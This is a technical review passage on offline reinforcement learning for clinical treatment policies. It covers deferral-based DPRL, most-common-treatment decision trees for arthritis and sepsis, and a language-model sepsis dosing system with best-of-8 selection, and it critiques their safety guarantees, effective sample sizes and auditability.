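This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. A policy with V = 0.9 and A = 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. The score favours a compromise between V and A, which is what a count rule produces. It also depends on which policies are compared, so adding one very bad policy would change all the scores. The difference between 0.65 and 0.63 is too small to settle which threshold is best.

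Agreement with clinicians, which Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues treat as a measure of safety, penalises a helpful departure from practice as much as a harmful one. It also favours inaction, because clinicians leave most controls alone in most hours. If they changed a control in 10% of hours, a policy that never changed it would have a disagreement of only 0.10, about the same as the count rule with a threshold of 10. In an earlier study of the same children, *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) warned that plain accuracy can overstate the performance of a model that predicts "same" too often. They used measures that give more weight to the rare changes, and the Balance Score would be more informative if it did too.

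Neither part of the score measures how much evidence each recommendation has. Two policies that each disagree with clinicians in 20% of hours would have the same A, even if one chose only common alternatives and the other chose actions that nobody had tried. Counting agreement separately for each control also hides untried combinations. Raising blood flow and lowering oxygen may each be common in a cluster even if no clinician ever did both in the same hour.

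A person can check the counts but cannot follow how the agent chooses among the supported actions. The agent estimates values with a separate model for each of three actions on each of four controls. Each model adds up the outputs of 30 decision trees with up to 16 end points each, so the policy depends on 360 trees. An auditor could confirm that an increase in oxygen had at least 5 cases in a cluster, but could not easily find out why the agent preferred it to leaving oxygen alone.

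The policy's output also doesn't show when it has too little evidence. Suppose a cluster contains 3 hours of "same" and 2 of "increase". No action reaches the threshold of 5, so the policy falls back on past frequencies, and its most probable action is "same". A clinician would see that answer in the same form as one based on 200 hours. The earlier ECMO study used decision trees of at most three questions to show where a model differed from clinicians, such as when the oxygen concentration was above 36% and had changed little in the past hour. Researchers could use similar trees to describe where the restricted policy departs from practice and where it falls back on past frequencies.

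### Recommending an action or deferring

DPRL marks the cases in which it has nothing to add. For each state, Sharma and colleagues define a set of allowed actions. An action a belongs to the set in state s if

n(s, a) ≥ N and Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the action appears in that state, and N is the threshold. V(s) is the average total reward that followed visits to the state, and Q(s, a) is the average when people then took action a. An allowed action has enough past cases, and its average reward is at least the average for the state. If no action is allowed, the output is DEFER.

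The table applies both rules to one decision, with a threshold of 10 and the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first three columns give successes out of recorded cases.

| A | B | C | SPIBB | DPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60 | 18 of 30 | 3 of 3 | B 90%, C 10% | B |
| 30 of 60 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 3 | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | DEFER |
| 36 of 60 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 3 | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | A |

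In the first row, DPRL recommends B every time and never C, so it limits what the agent does as well as what it learns. In the second row, A has enough cases but a success rate below the overall average of 54%, while B and C have too few cases. Both methods leave practice unchanged, but only DPRL's output shows this to the user. In the third row, DPRL changes practice more than the other method does. It recommends A every time because A did slightly better than average, even though B and C have too few cases for a fair comparison.

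Unlike DPRL, SPIBB needs the true probabilities with which existing practice chooses each action. In medicine, nobody knows the exact probabilities with which doctors choose treatments, so the ECMO researchers estimated them from the same counts that they used for the threshold. Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB's worst results became clearly worse when it used estimated probabilities.

### Planning from one decision point to the next

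When the number of distinct states is limited, DPRL can plan several decisions ahead. It keeps only the decision points, the states with at least one allowed action. For each allowed action, it looks up which decision point people reached next, how many steps that took and how much reward they collected on the way. It then finds the best combination of allowed actions over this smaller set of states, much as the method for hypotension did with its 19 regions.

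DPRL can use data from rarely visited states without requiring the agent to act in them. Suppose doctors often give drug B in a common state, and the patients then end up in hundreds of different states that each appear only once or twice. A pessimistic method would rate B lower because it leads to states with little data. DPRL counts how often doctors chose B in the common state and credits B with whatever reward followed. Sharma and colleagues built a small test problem of this kind, and the pessimistic method did poorly on it even with fairly large datasets.

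Patient readings vary continuously, so a second version of DPRL counts neighbours, meaning past cases within a fixed distance of the current one. It defers unless some action was taken in at least N neighbours and had results at least as good as the neighbours' average. This version plans only one step ahead. It picks the action with the best average result, assuming doctors will carry on as usual afterwards, so it cannot find a pair of treatments that work well only together.

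The continuous version of DPRL has no trained value model. It estimates an action's value by averaging over particular past cases, and an auditor could list those cases and recompute the estimate. That is a clear advantage over the ECMO policy's 360 trees, although nobody can read either policy as a whole.

### Results in a grid, five games and intensive care

The main test in a simple setting used a grid of 100 squares and a simulated "careless expert", which moved perfectly except in a few squares, where it chose the worst move 90% of the time. DPRL matched the other methods' average results, and its worst runs were better than theirs. Raising the threshold excluded the best move in more squares but made the agent's choice among the remaining moves more reliable. The test suits DPRL well because the expert's few errors are large and repeated. An expert who made many small errors would leave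 fewer obvious corrections.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the continuous version on five Atari games. They gave each method 100,000 recorded steps, which mixed moves from a fully trained agent and a half-trained one. DPRL learned good policies in all five. The best threshold was always 5, the lowest they tried, so good scores did not require much evidence for each action. They measured the distance between states using 16-number codes learned by a neural network, so a person could not easily judge whether two "neighbours" were alike.

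The medical test used hypotension records from the same Boston hospital as the 19-region policy, with 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. DPRL learned from 500 intensive care stays. With a threshold of 50 neighbours, it deferred more than 95% of the time and was the only method with a higher estimated value than the doctors. CQL, SPIBB and the pessimistic method did no better than the doctors.

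Here the researchers set the distance measure by hand, combining 29 features with fixed weights, such as 15 for lactate and 3 for creatinine, so a doctor can see what counts as similar and object to it. In the theory each stay counts once, but in the experiments the researchers included every neighbouring time step to make the averages more stable, so 50 neighbours may again come from far fewer than 50 patients.

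Confounding can also affect the value condition, and raising the threshold does not correct it, because more cases of the same kind repeat the same bias. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates of the doctors' behaviour and the policies' values are imperfect.

### What the guarantee permits

For the version with distinct states, Sharma and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse than existing practice the learned policy can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no greater than

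V_max / (1 − γ) × √(ln(C/δ) / N)

V_max is the highest possible value of a policy, and C is the number of state–action pairs with at least N cases. The discount γ sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%.

Take a threshold of 50, 100 qualifying pairs, a 5% chance of failure and a discount of 0.9:

10 × √(ln(100/0.05) / 50) = 10 × √(7.60/50) ≈ 3.9

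The permitted loss is 3.9 times V_max. Values in this setting lie between 0 and V_max, so no policy could lose more than V_max, and the guarantee rules out nothing. It begins to exclude outcomes only when the threshold passes about 760, or about 530 if just 10 pairs qualified. With the discount of 0.99 that the ECMO study used, the threshold would have to pass about 76,000 for 100 pairs, which is more than ten times the number of hours in that study's records.

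The last line of the proof has 2N where the theorem has N, but the earlier steps support the theorem as stated. With 2N, the bound would permit a loss of 2.8 times V_max at a threshold of 50, and the threshold would have to be about 380 for the bound to be informative. The theorem's bound is also uninformative at 50.

SPIBB's guarantee is much looser. It depends on the total number of states and actions, including those that never appear in the data. For 25 states with four actions each, and the same threshold, discount and chance of failure, it permits a loss of about 40 times V_max, minus the policy's estimated gain. Sharma and colleagues are therefore right that their bound is tighter, and adding unvisited states does not weaken it. But at thresholds a hospital could meet, the evidence that both methods are safe comes from experiments rather than the theorems.

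### When a policy mostly defers

Sharma and colleagues argue that physicians could review DPRL's recommendations much faster than those of other methods. They did not test this, but it is plausible. The 1,000 stays in their evaluation had about 58 decisions each, so a policy that defers more than 95% of the time would make fewer than three recommendations per stay on average. A reviewer could examine each one together with its 50 or more neighbours, which would be impractical for 58 recommendations.

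A short list of recommendations is easier to audit, but it does not make the policy easier to predict. Someone who always guessed "defer" would be right more than 95% of the time without understanding the exceptions. A fairer test would be to have people predict when the policy will make a recommendation and what it will be. In the continuous version, the answer depends on how many past cases lie within a fixed distance in 29 dimensions, which nobody can judge at the bedside. The version with distinct states could at least come with a printed list of its decision points.

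Deferral might still help if people already know existing practice and need to learn only the differences. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this idea with a simple maze in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Participants first memorised the strategy of a player called Alice, who went up in the lower half, went down in the upper half and stayed put if blocked. They then predicted an agent's moves using a decision tree. Some trees gave the agent's move in every case, while others gave it only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise read "same as Alice".

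The trees that referred to Alice never did significantly better than the full trees. When both trees were large, or when the full tree was smaller, people answered faster with the full tree. When the "same as Alice" tree had about half as many end points as the full tree, there was no significant difference in speed, accuracy or perceived difficulty. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's strategy in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter explanation.

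Doctors know their own practice far better than the participants knew Alice's, and a complete description of treatment in intensive care would not fit into 10 end points. Both differences favour deferral. But medical practice varies. If doctors choose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, nobody can tell from "same as practice" what the next patient will receive. The study gives reason to doubt that leaving out the familiar part is enough to make a policy legible. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) aims for legibility by directly limiting the length of the explanation while improving the policy. A count rule instead requires evidence, and may produce a short explanation only by luck.

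DPRL's output also doesn't show why the policy defers. In the second row of the earlier table, B succeeded in 5 of 8 cases, so the policy defers even though one option looks promising. In another state, it might defer because there are almost no cases of any action. A doctor would want to know which of these applies, so the designers could show the counts and success rates next to the word DEFER.

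The policy leaves most of the difficult decisions to people, since rare situations and rarely used treatments have too few past cases to pass the count. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) defends this kind of choice, arguing that forcing a decision can be harmful when evidence is weak. When the policy defers, doctors treat the patient as they already would, so care is no worse than current practice, but they get no help with the patients for whom advice would be most welcome. It is safest to describe such a system as a source of occasional suggestions, not as an agent that treats low blood pressure.

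A system that handles routine cases can also make people worse at the ones it passes to them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, showed that common deferral methods send people a skewed mix of cases. On chest X-rays, methods set to defer about 10% of all cases deferred 38% to 48% of those from the rarer class. They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. People were right 75% of the time with an even mix, but 65% or 66% when 90% of the images were of one type, and they made more mistakes on the common type. After a long run of identical answers, they seemed to expect a change and switched wrongly.

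Workload can have a similar effect. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how people's accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. It describes a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical.

Neither problem should be serious when DPRL defers more than 95% of the time, because doctors still see nearly the usual mix of patients and make nearly all the decisions they made before. With more data or a lower threshold, DPRL would advise on more of the common situations, and the decisions left entirely to doctors would increasingly be the rare ones, for which doctors also have few precedents.

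## Arthritis and sepsis: recommending the most common treatments

DPRL leaves rare situations to doctors, whereas a method that Matsson and colleagues published in 2025 always has a recommendation. It ranks treatments by how often doctors gave them to similar patients and recommends only those at the top. Other researchers had already built readable models of doctors' decisions. *Poetree* (2022) used decision trees to describe how doctors choose treatments, and *Explaining by Imitating* learned a transparent model of decision-making from records alone. Those models were meant mainly for understanding practice, but Matsson and colleagues used the description of what doctors do to recommend treatments.

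### A ranked list for each group of patients

Each path through the researchers' decision tree ends in a leaf, a group of patients whom doctors tended to treat in a similar way, and the policy allows only the k most common treatments in that leaf. In the basic version, called MC for "most common", the probability of treatment a in state s is

π(a|s) = μ̂(a|s) / Z_k if a is one of the k most common treatments, and 0 otherwise

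Here μ̂(a|s) is the tree's estimate of how often doctors choose treatment a for such patients, and Z_k is the sum of these estimates over the k allowed treatments. In practice, the doctor would pick from the list and could use the probabilities as a guide. Another version, MC+O, chooses the allowed treatment with the best average outcome in the leaf.

Suppose a leaf contains 200 past decisions. Doctors chose treatment A 100 times, B 60 times, C 30 times and D 10 times, and the average outcome scores were 1, 2, 4 and 6 respectively.

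| k | MC | MC+O |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 100% | A |
| 2 | A 62.5%, B 37.5% | B |
| 3 | A 52.6%, B 31.6%, C 15.8% | C |
| 4 | A 50%, B 30%, C 15%, D 5% | D |

Z_k also determines how well the MC policy can be evaluated from the records. For a single decision, patients who received an allowed treatment have a weight of 1/Z_k and everyone else has a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is about Z_k times the number of patients. After four decisions in leaves like this one, the effective sample size would be about 6% of the patients for k = 1, 41% for k = 2 and 81% for k = 3. The MC+O policy with k = 3 always gives C, which only 15% of patients received, so about 1 patient in 2,000 would match it four times in a row.

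Ranking treatments by how often doctors chose them does not guarantee a minimum number of cases for each. If doctors chose A 196 times in a leaf, B three times and C once, k = 3 would allow C based on a single case. If that patient did well, MC+O would recommend C to everyone in the leaf. With k = 1, the recommended treatment always has at least as many cases as any other, but designers who want a larger k would need to add a minimum count.

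### Staying on a drug or changing it

Rheumatoid arthritis is a long-term disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Patients often stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, so a single tree fitted to their treatments mostly asks what they are already taking, then repeats similar questions for each drug. Matsson and colleagues therefore used one tree to predict whether a patient will change treatment and another to predict the new treatment. If p is the probability of a change and q(j) is the second tree's probability for treatment j, then

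P(stay on current treatment) = 1 − p

P(change to j) = p × q(j) / (1 − q(current))

Suppose a patient is taking treatment A and has a 20% chance of switching. If the second tree gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, removing A and rescaling the rest gives B, C and D 60%, 30% and 10%. Multiplying these by the 20% chance of switching gives final probabilities of 12% for B, 6% for C and 2% for D, with the remaining 80% for A.

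The researchers added a third tree for the first decision, when most patients start a TNF inhibitor, a drug that blocks a protein involved in inflammation. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the three trees together scored 94.9 at predicting arthritis treatments. A single tree scored 92.0, and a neural network that used the patient's full history scored 91.8. For sepsis, the network scored 88.1 and the three trees scored 86.8. Using a readable model therefore reduced accuracy slightly or not at all.

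Much of that accuracy comes from patients' tendency to stay on the same drug. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, a tree given only the previous arthritis treatment scored 94.7, while one given only the patient's current condition scored 58.8. A high average can hide failures when treatment changes. In sepsis, a model given only the previous doses predicted later decisions well but was highly inaccurate early on, when doctors adjust doses most.

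### Tests on two very different diseases

The arthritis data came from 1,565 patients in a US registry who had at least two years of follow-up and typically four treatment decisions. The eight options were no drug, a conventional drug such as methotrexate, and three newer classes of drug, each given alone or with a conventional drug. The reward was 10 minus the patient's disease activity score at the next visit. A score of 10 marks the boundary between low and moderate disease activity, so a positive reward means low activity.

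The sepsis data covered the first 24 hours of treatment for 11,482 patients from MIMIC-III. Each patient typically had six treatment decisions, each a choice among the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations. The rewards were also the AI Clinician's, 100 for survival and −100 for death.

Matsson and colleagues split each dataset into training and test patients in 50 different ways and repeated the whole process for each split. The test sets had about 779 arthritis patients and 2,297 sepsis patients. For comparison, they also trained four reinforcement-learning policies: Q-learning on grouped patient states, Q-learning with a neural network, BCQ and CQL. The table shows a typical result across the 50 splits. "ESS" is the effective sample size.

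| Policy | Arthritis value | Arthritis ESS | Sepsis value | Sepsis ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| MC, k = 1 | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| MC, k = 2 | 0.0 | 566 | 74.6 | 278 |
| MC, k = 3 | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| MC+O, k = 2 | 1.2 | 19 | 80.7 | 15.5 |
| MC+O, k = 3 | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Q-learning | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
| Q-learning with a network | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
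| BCQ | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| CQL | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random choice | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Recommending the most common treatment gave an effective sample size of 406 for arthritis, compared with 3 to 7 for the reinforcement-learning policies. For sepsis, it gave 64, compared with 2 to 19. This is strong evidence that tightly limiting a policy's actions makes the policy easier to evaluate from records.

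The limit helps much less in sepsis, where the effective sample size of 64 is under 3% of the test patients. Doctors treating sepsis make more decisions and choose among more options, so few patients receive the most common dose every time. Allowing the three most common doses raised the effective sample size about tenfold, to 629.

In arthritis, the estimated average disease activity score is 9.3 for k = 1, compared with 11.1 under doctors' practice. In sepsis, the estimated survival rate is 87.6% for k = 3, compared with 85.8%. The researchers describe the arthritis policy's confidence interval as well separated from that of practice. However, their intervals show only the middle half of the 50 results, which come from overlapping sets of patients, so the intervals understate the uncertainty about how new patients would fare.

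### Why random doses came out on top

A policy that chose sepsis doses at random had the highest estimated value, 97.9, which would mean that 99% of patients survive under it. The effective sample size of 1.6 explains this result. About 86% of the patients survived, so if nearly all the weight falls on one patient, the estimate will be close to 100 about six times in seven, whatever the policy.

The paper calls 97.9 an average, but it must be a median. A quarter of the estimates were 59.7 or lower and none could exceed 100, so the mean could not have been above about 90. A careful reader would see a warning in the wide spread and in the weights, whose distribution Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining. But someone who saw only a ranking by estimated value would choose the random policy. The high values of several learned policies, such as 89.3 on an effective sample size of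 1.7, are no more trustworthy than the random policy's.

The results for BCQ and CQL are more surprising, because both methods try to keep the agent near recorded behaviour. But both then choose the action with the highest estimated value, even if only a minority of doctors chose it. In the example leaf, treatment B is 60% as common as A, so it would pass the relative threshold of 0.3 that BCQ used for Atari games. If an agent chose B at four visits in a row, fewer than 1% of patients, or about 6 out of 779, would have received the same treatments. BCQ's actual effective sample size for arthritis was 7.3.

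The ratios multiply from visit to visit, as *Comment* (2020), a response to a paper on sequences of treatments, also notes. Adding a little randomness to the policy does not solve the problem. In Matsson's thesis, a Q-learning policy for arthritis had an effective sample size of 3, and giving every treatment at least a 1% chance of being chosen raised it only to 5.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to copy doctors' sepsis doses, but even this imitation had an effective sample size of only 2.46 out of 500. They calculated this by comparing the network with a separately trained model of the doctors, and small differences between the two models multiplied over each patient's stay.

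The MC policies avoid such differences because the same trees supply both the recommendations and the probabilities used to evaluate them. With k = 8 in arthritis, the policy is identical to the trees' model of practice, so every patient has the same weight even if the model is wrong. A large effective sample size therefore does not show that the trees describe doctors' decisions correctly. With k = 1, a large effective sample size gives some independent information, because only patients who received the recommended treatment every time can have nonzero weight. On average, at least 406 of the 779 arthritis patients must have received it every time.

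### The price of choosing by outcome

The MC policy does not use treatment outcomes. When the researchers used outcomes to choose among the three most common arthritis treatments, the estimated value rose from −0.5 to 3.2, but the effective sample size fell from 639 to 17. Using outcomes to choose between only the two most common reduced the effective sample size from 566 to 19. In sepsis, using outcomes to choose among the three most common treatments raised the estimated value from 75.1 to 85.3 but left an effective sample size of about 7.

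Both policies allow the same treatments, so the list alone does not make a policy testable. The MC policy keeps the treatments in the proportions doctors used, while MC+O picks one of them, often a less common one. Because MC+O picks the highest of several noisy averages, its choice may look best partly by chance.

MC+O's comparison of arthritis treatments adds another bias. For the current drug, it averages the outcomes of patients in one leaf of the switching tree who stayed on their treatment. For a new drug, it averages the outcomes of patients in a leaf of the other tree who changed to that drug. In the trees printed in the thesis, the switching tree separates many patients by disease activity, but the other tree splits only on the previous treatment. For a very ill patient, the method may therefore compare very ill patients who stayed on their drug with patients who changed drugs at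 any level of illness, which can make changing look better than it is.

Matsson and colleagues advise caution about these estimates because of their high variance. They also warn that unrecorded differences between patients in the same leaf could bias the estimated value upwards.

### What the tree adds and what the limit adds

The tree makes the policy readable, and the limit of k treatments lets researchers test it using the records. Researchers could apply the same limit to a neural network's predictions of what doctors do, which would keep the recommendations common but hide the reasons for them. A tree trained to maximise reward without the limit would be readable but could recommend treatments almost nobody has tried. Matsson and colleagues built their MC policies only from trees, so the experiments do not measure the two effects separately.

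A reader can work out from the printed arthritis trees that staying on the current treatment was the most common choice in every group of patients. The switching tree has eight leaves, and in seven of them fewer than half of the patients changed treatment. The eighth covers the 1% of cases in which patients on a conventional drug had high disease activity and had been ill for no more than 3.5 years. Of these patients, 62% changed treatment. According to the other tree, 55% of patients who moved off a conventional drug began taking a TNF inhibitor together with a conventional drug. That makes 34% of this group (0.62 × 0.55), compared with the 38% who stayed on their treatment.

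For these trees, the k = 1 policy after the first decision is therefore to keep the current treatment. The researchers refitted the trees for each of the 50 divisions, so some of the tested policies may have differed slightly. A doctor could learn this rule in seconds and would also see that it keeps patients on a drug even when their disease activity is high. It does so because, at any one visit, most doctors in the records did not change the treatment. This problem would be harder to find in BCQ's networks.

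Reading the rule also raises doubts about its estimated benefit. Patients tend to stay on drugs that work for them, so those whose treatment matches the policy at every visit may be the ones who responded well. The evaluation adjusts for recorded differences, but the largest leaf combines everyone below high disease activity, from patients in remission to those with moderate symptoms. In another experiment, the researchers increased the probability of changing treatment, and the estimated disease activity again fell for most values of k, though with much more variance. Because the estimates favour both less and more switching, they are a poor guide to whether doctors should switch treatments more often.

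The readable form can also reveal mistakes. The thesis and its printed tree give non-TNF drugs as the most common choice for patients coming off a period without treatment, while the paper gives TNF inhibitors. An outsider can spot the discrepancy by comparing the two, but would need the data to tell which is right. Matsson and colleagues published their code, and researchers can follow public instructions to prepare the sepsis data. The arthritis records require a commercial subscription, so the arthritis work is much harder to audit.

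However, a tree can be hard to read. Matsson's thesis contrasts a two-question tree, which anyone can follow, with a 100-leaf tree, which is hard to take in. The researchers considered trees with up to nine levels of questions and leaves containing as little as 1% of the data, and they selected trees for accuracy, not brevity. They printed the arthritis trees but not the sepsis ones, and they did not test whether doctors could predict either policy's recommendations.

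Raising k makes the policy easier to evaluate but its advice less specific. With k = 1, the policy recommends one treatment for each patient. With k = 3, it recommends three of the eight options for an arthritis patient, and the estimated value applies only if doctors choose among them in the same proportions as before. With k = 8, the effective sample size is as large as possible, but the policy is the same as what doctors were already doing.

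An auditor would also want to know which patients the evidence is thin for, which a single effective sample size cannot show. The thesis describes a separate method that compares policies on a few real patients who represent common situations. In one example, the AI Clinician recommended more aggressive use of vasopressors than doctors did for one of ten such patients. The value estimate was less certain for people who resembled that patient at the start of treatment than for people who resembled a healthier one. A doctor could review that recommendation without understanding the AI Clinician's whole policy.

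### When the common treatment is wrong

A treatment may be common because of habit, cost or outdated advice, and a policy that recommends the most common treatment would then repeat the mistake more consistently than doctors do. Matsson notes in an earlier thesis, *Understanding and Evaluating Policies for Sequential Decision-Making*, that it is still unclear which arthritis drugs work best for individual patients and that practice varies widely. Under those conditions, a treatment's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

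Recommending the most common treatments puts new drugs at a disadvantage. From 2012 to 2021, TNF inhibitors were the most common first choice among the newer arthritis drugs in the registry, but doctors increasingly prescribed a more recent class, JAK inhibitors. A tree fitted to the whole decade would weight all years equally, so it would be slow to recommend a better drug that doctors were still adopting.

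Matsson and colleagues argue that standardising common treatments could reduce unjustified differences between doctors, and that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value". They do not promise that common treatments are the best. Their first argument depends on the differences between doctors being unjustified. If a doctor avoids the usual drug because of a side effect that the patient's records omit, following the majority would harm the patient.

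The argument about evaluation is stronger. A hospital that must choose a policy from old records alone has good reason to prefer an estimated gain based on hundreds of patients over a larger one based on two. An evaluation can also show that the common treatment does worse than current practice, if the records include the important differences between patients.

The argument justifies limiting what doctors adopt from past data, but it gives no reason to limit what researchers study. Arthritis decisions are months apart, which leaves time to enrol patients in a trial and assign them at random to a common drug or a promising rare one. A treatment that is only the fourth most common in the records could then be recommended if it did well in the trial.

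## A language model limited to 25 treatment choices

When Matsson and colleagues used outcomes to choose among common treatments, their records contained too few matching patients to test the result. Pei and colleagues combined doctors' habits and patients' outcomes differently in R-LLMC, a system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis every four hours. It chooses from a grid of 25 options like the AI Clinician's. A language model trained on doctors' choices suggests several options, a separate value model picks one, and another language model writes a justification.

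### Exact probabilities from a text model

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a doctor asked a general chatbot for a dose, the answer could contain any text, and it would be only one sample of what the chatbot might have written. Off-policy evaluation needs the probability of every treatment, which a single answer doesn't provide.

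Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model, to answer in a fixed form: a vasopressor level from 0 to 4, then a fluid level from 0 to 4. Its input is a line of labelled readings, such as a heart rate of 74 marked "normal". Where the first digit is due, the program ignores every token except the five valid digits and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. It then does the same for the fluid digit, once for each vasopressor level. The probability of a pair is

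p(v, f) = p(v) × p(f | v)

If vasopressor level 2 has a probability of 20%, and fluid level 3 has a probability of 50% when vasopressor level 2 is chosen, the pair has a probability of 10%. Six short calculations give the exact probabilities of all 25 pairs, and the system cannot produce an answer outside these 25 combinations.

### Drawing eight candidates and keeping one

R-LLMC draws eight pairs at random from these probabilities. Some pairs repeat, so it has between four and five different candidates on average. The value model gives each candidate two estimates of long-term value, based on whether past patients survived. R-LLMC drops candidates whose two estimates differ by more than a set amount, which can be a sign of too little data. If that would drop all of them, it keeps them all. It then recommends the candidate whose lower estimate is highest.

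This is a form of best-of-N sampling, with N = 8. The chance that a treatment wins has an exact formula:

π(a) = F(a)ᴺ − F⁻(a)ᴺ

F(a) is the total probability that the language model gives to treatment a and everything ranked below it, and F⁻(a) is the same total without a. Suppose there are four treatments, A to D, that all pass the disagreement test, and the value model ranks D highest, then C, B and A.

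| Treatment | Language model | After best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.4% |
| B | 30% | 16% |
| C | 15% | 50% |
| D | 5% | 34% |

The number of draws limits how far selection can move the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the language model's probabilities is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8, the limit is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Always giving a treatment that the language model would give 30% of the time also produces a divergence of about 1.2 nats. The divergence in the example above is 1.1 nats.

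*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, though researchers had often treated it as exact. With two equally likely options, for example, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with the number of draws. The formula is close to exact when every option is unlikely, which is often true of long passages of text but not of a list of 25 treatments when a few of them are likely.

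A doctor may find a simpler limit more meaningful. A treatment's probability can rise at most eightfold, because it can be chosen only if it is among the eight draws. A treatment at 1% can reach 7.7%, and one at 0.1% can reach 0.8%. There is no similar limit on how far a probability can fall. In the example, doctors' most common treatment almost disappears, even though the policy stays within its limit of 1.2 nats.

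Best-of-8 therefore makes rare treatments unlikely without forbidding them. The language model gives all 25 pairs a nonzero probability, so with enough draws the value model would in effect choose from the whole grid.

### Where the estimated gain came from

The researchers trained R-LLMC on 4,043 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on another 500. On a scale from −1 to 1, its estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). A larger language model gave almost the same difference, 0.226.

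The gain looks too large. The scale discounts later outcomes slightly, so saving every patient would score about 0.92 for stays of average length. A score of 0.881 therefore implies that about 98% of patients would survive, compared with the 85% who did.

The estimate combines a model's prediction with a correction based on reweighted patients. The effective sample size for R-LLMC was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. The confidence interval treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training them.

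A second estimate, which uses only the model's prediction and avoids the extreme weights, gives a gain of 0.118, a little over half as much. The table gives this second estimate for several alternatives. The last column shows how often the policy's probability for the doctor's actual treatment differed from the estimated clinician probability by more than a factor of 20. In those cases, the researchers had to cap the ratio of the two probabilities in the first estimate.

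| How the treatment is chosen | Estimated value | Ratios capped |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.567 | 0% |
| Language model before training on doctors' choices | 0.308 | 89% |
| Language model after that training, one draw | 0.583 | – |
| The same model, best of 8 (R-LLMC) | 0.685 | 47% |
| Small numerical network, one draw | 0.583 | 0.2% |
| The same network, best of 8 | 0.711 | 48% |
| Value model's favourite among all 25 | 0.684 | 92% |

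After training on doctors' choices, the language model performed about as well as the clinicians, and selection accounted for the rest of the gain. A small network trained on the same readings as plain numbers did just as well before selection and slightly better after it, so the gain did not depend on using a language model. Selecting from four draws worked as well as selecting from eight. The disagreement test barely changed this estimate, but without it the first estimate was 1.022, higher than any real policy could score.

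On these figures, letting the value model choose freely from all 25 treatments gave no better result than R-LLMC, which kept to the language model's suggestions and stayed closer to the records. The policy was still not close to the records, though, and with best-of-8 almost half of the ratios needed capping. Since selection can raise a probability only eightfold, most of these cases were probably treatments that doctors gave and selection had almost eliminated.

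The second estimate is not independent evidence either, because the value model that picks treatments and the models that score the finished policy were trained on the same patients. If a treatment did well among those patients by chance, both would tend to overrate it.

### A second hospital

Pei and colleagues then applied the language model, unchanged, to 571 intensive care patients at Peking University Third Hospital, 34% of whom died. They retrained the value model on local data and reduced the choice to five vasopressor levels. R-LLMC's estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.058, with a confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the data are consistent with no benefit.

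This evaluation had a firmer basis than the first. The researchers blended each policy with an estimate of local practice until no treatment's probability differed from that estimate by more than a factor of 20. Blending prevents extreme weights, but it pulls every policy towards local practice, which shrinks any real differences between the policies. When the small numerical network replaced the language model, selection slightly lowered the second kind of estimate. The benefit of selection, which had looked robust in Boston, may therefore depend on the hospital.

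### What a reviewer can and cannot check

An auditor can confirm that R-LLMC never recommends anything outside the grid and can compute the exact probability of each recommendation without running the system thousands of times. Pei and colleagues used these probabilities to map when the policy starts each drug in the first three decisions of a stay. The policy started vasopressors mostly in patients with low blood pressure and high lactate, and rarely in stable ones. A doctor could spot a gross error on this map, although it shows only two of the 20 variables.

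The auditor can't look up the evidence for a recommendation because the language model supplies a guess about what doctors would do, not a list of cases. The models of past behaviour in robot control have the same limitation. Pei and colleagues warn that drawing candidates from the language model "does not by itself guarantee logged-data coverage for every selected action". The value model also has to extrapolate for rarely used treatments. If the designers required a minimum number of similar patients, as in DPRL, before drawing candidates, each candidate would have past cases the auditor could check.

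People also cannot see why the value model prefers one candidate, because it consists of three neural networks whose output is a number. The written rationale does not explain the preference either, because the model that writes it receives the chosen treatment and up to four sets of recent readings, but none of the value model's scores. Pei and colleagues state that the text is not an account of how the system made its choice.

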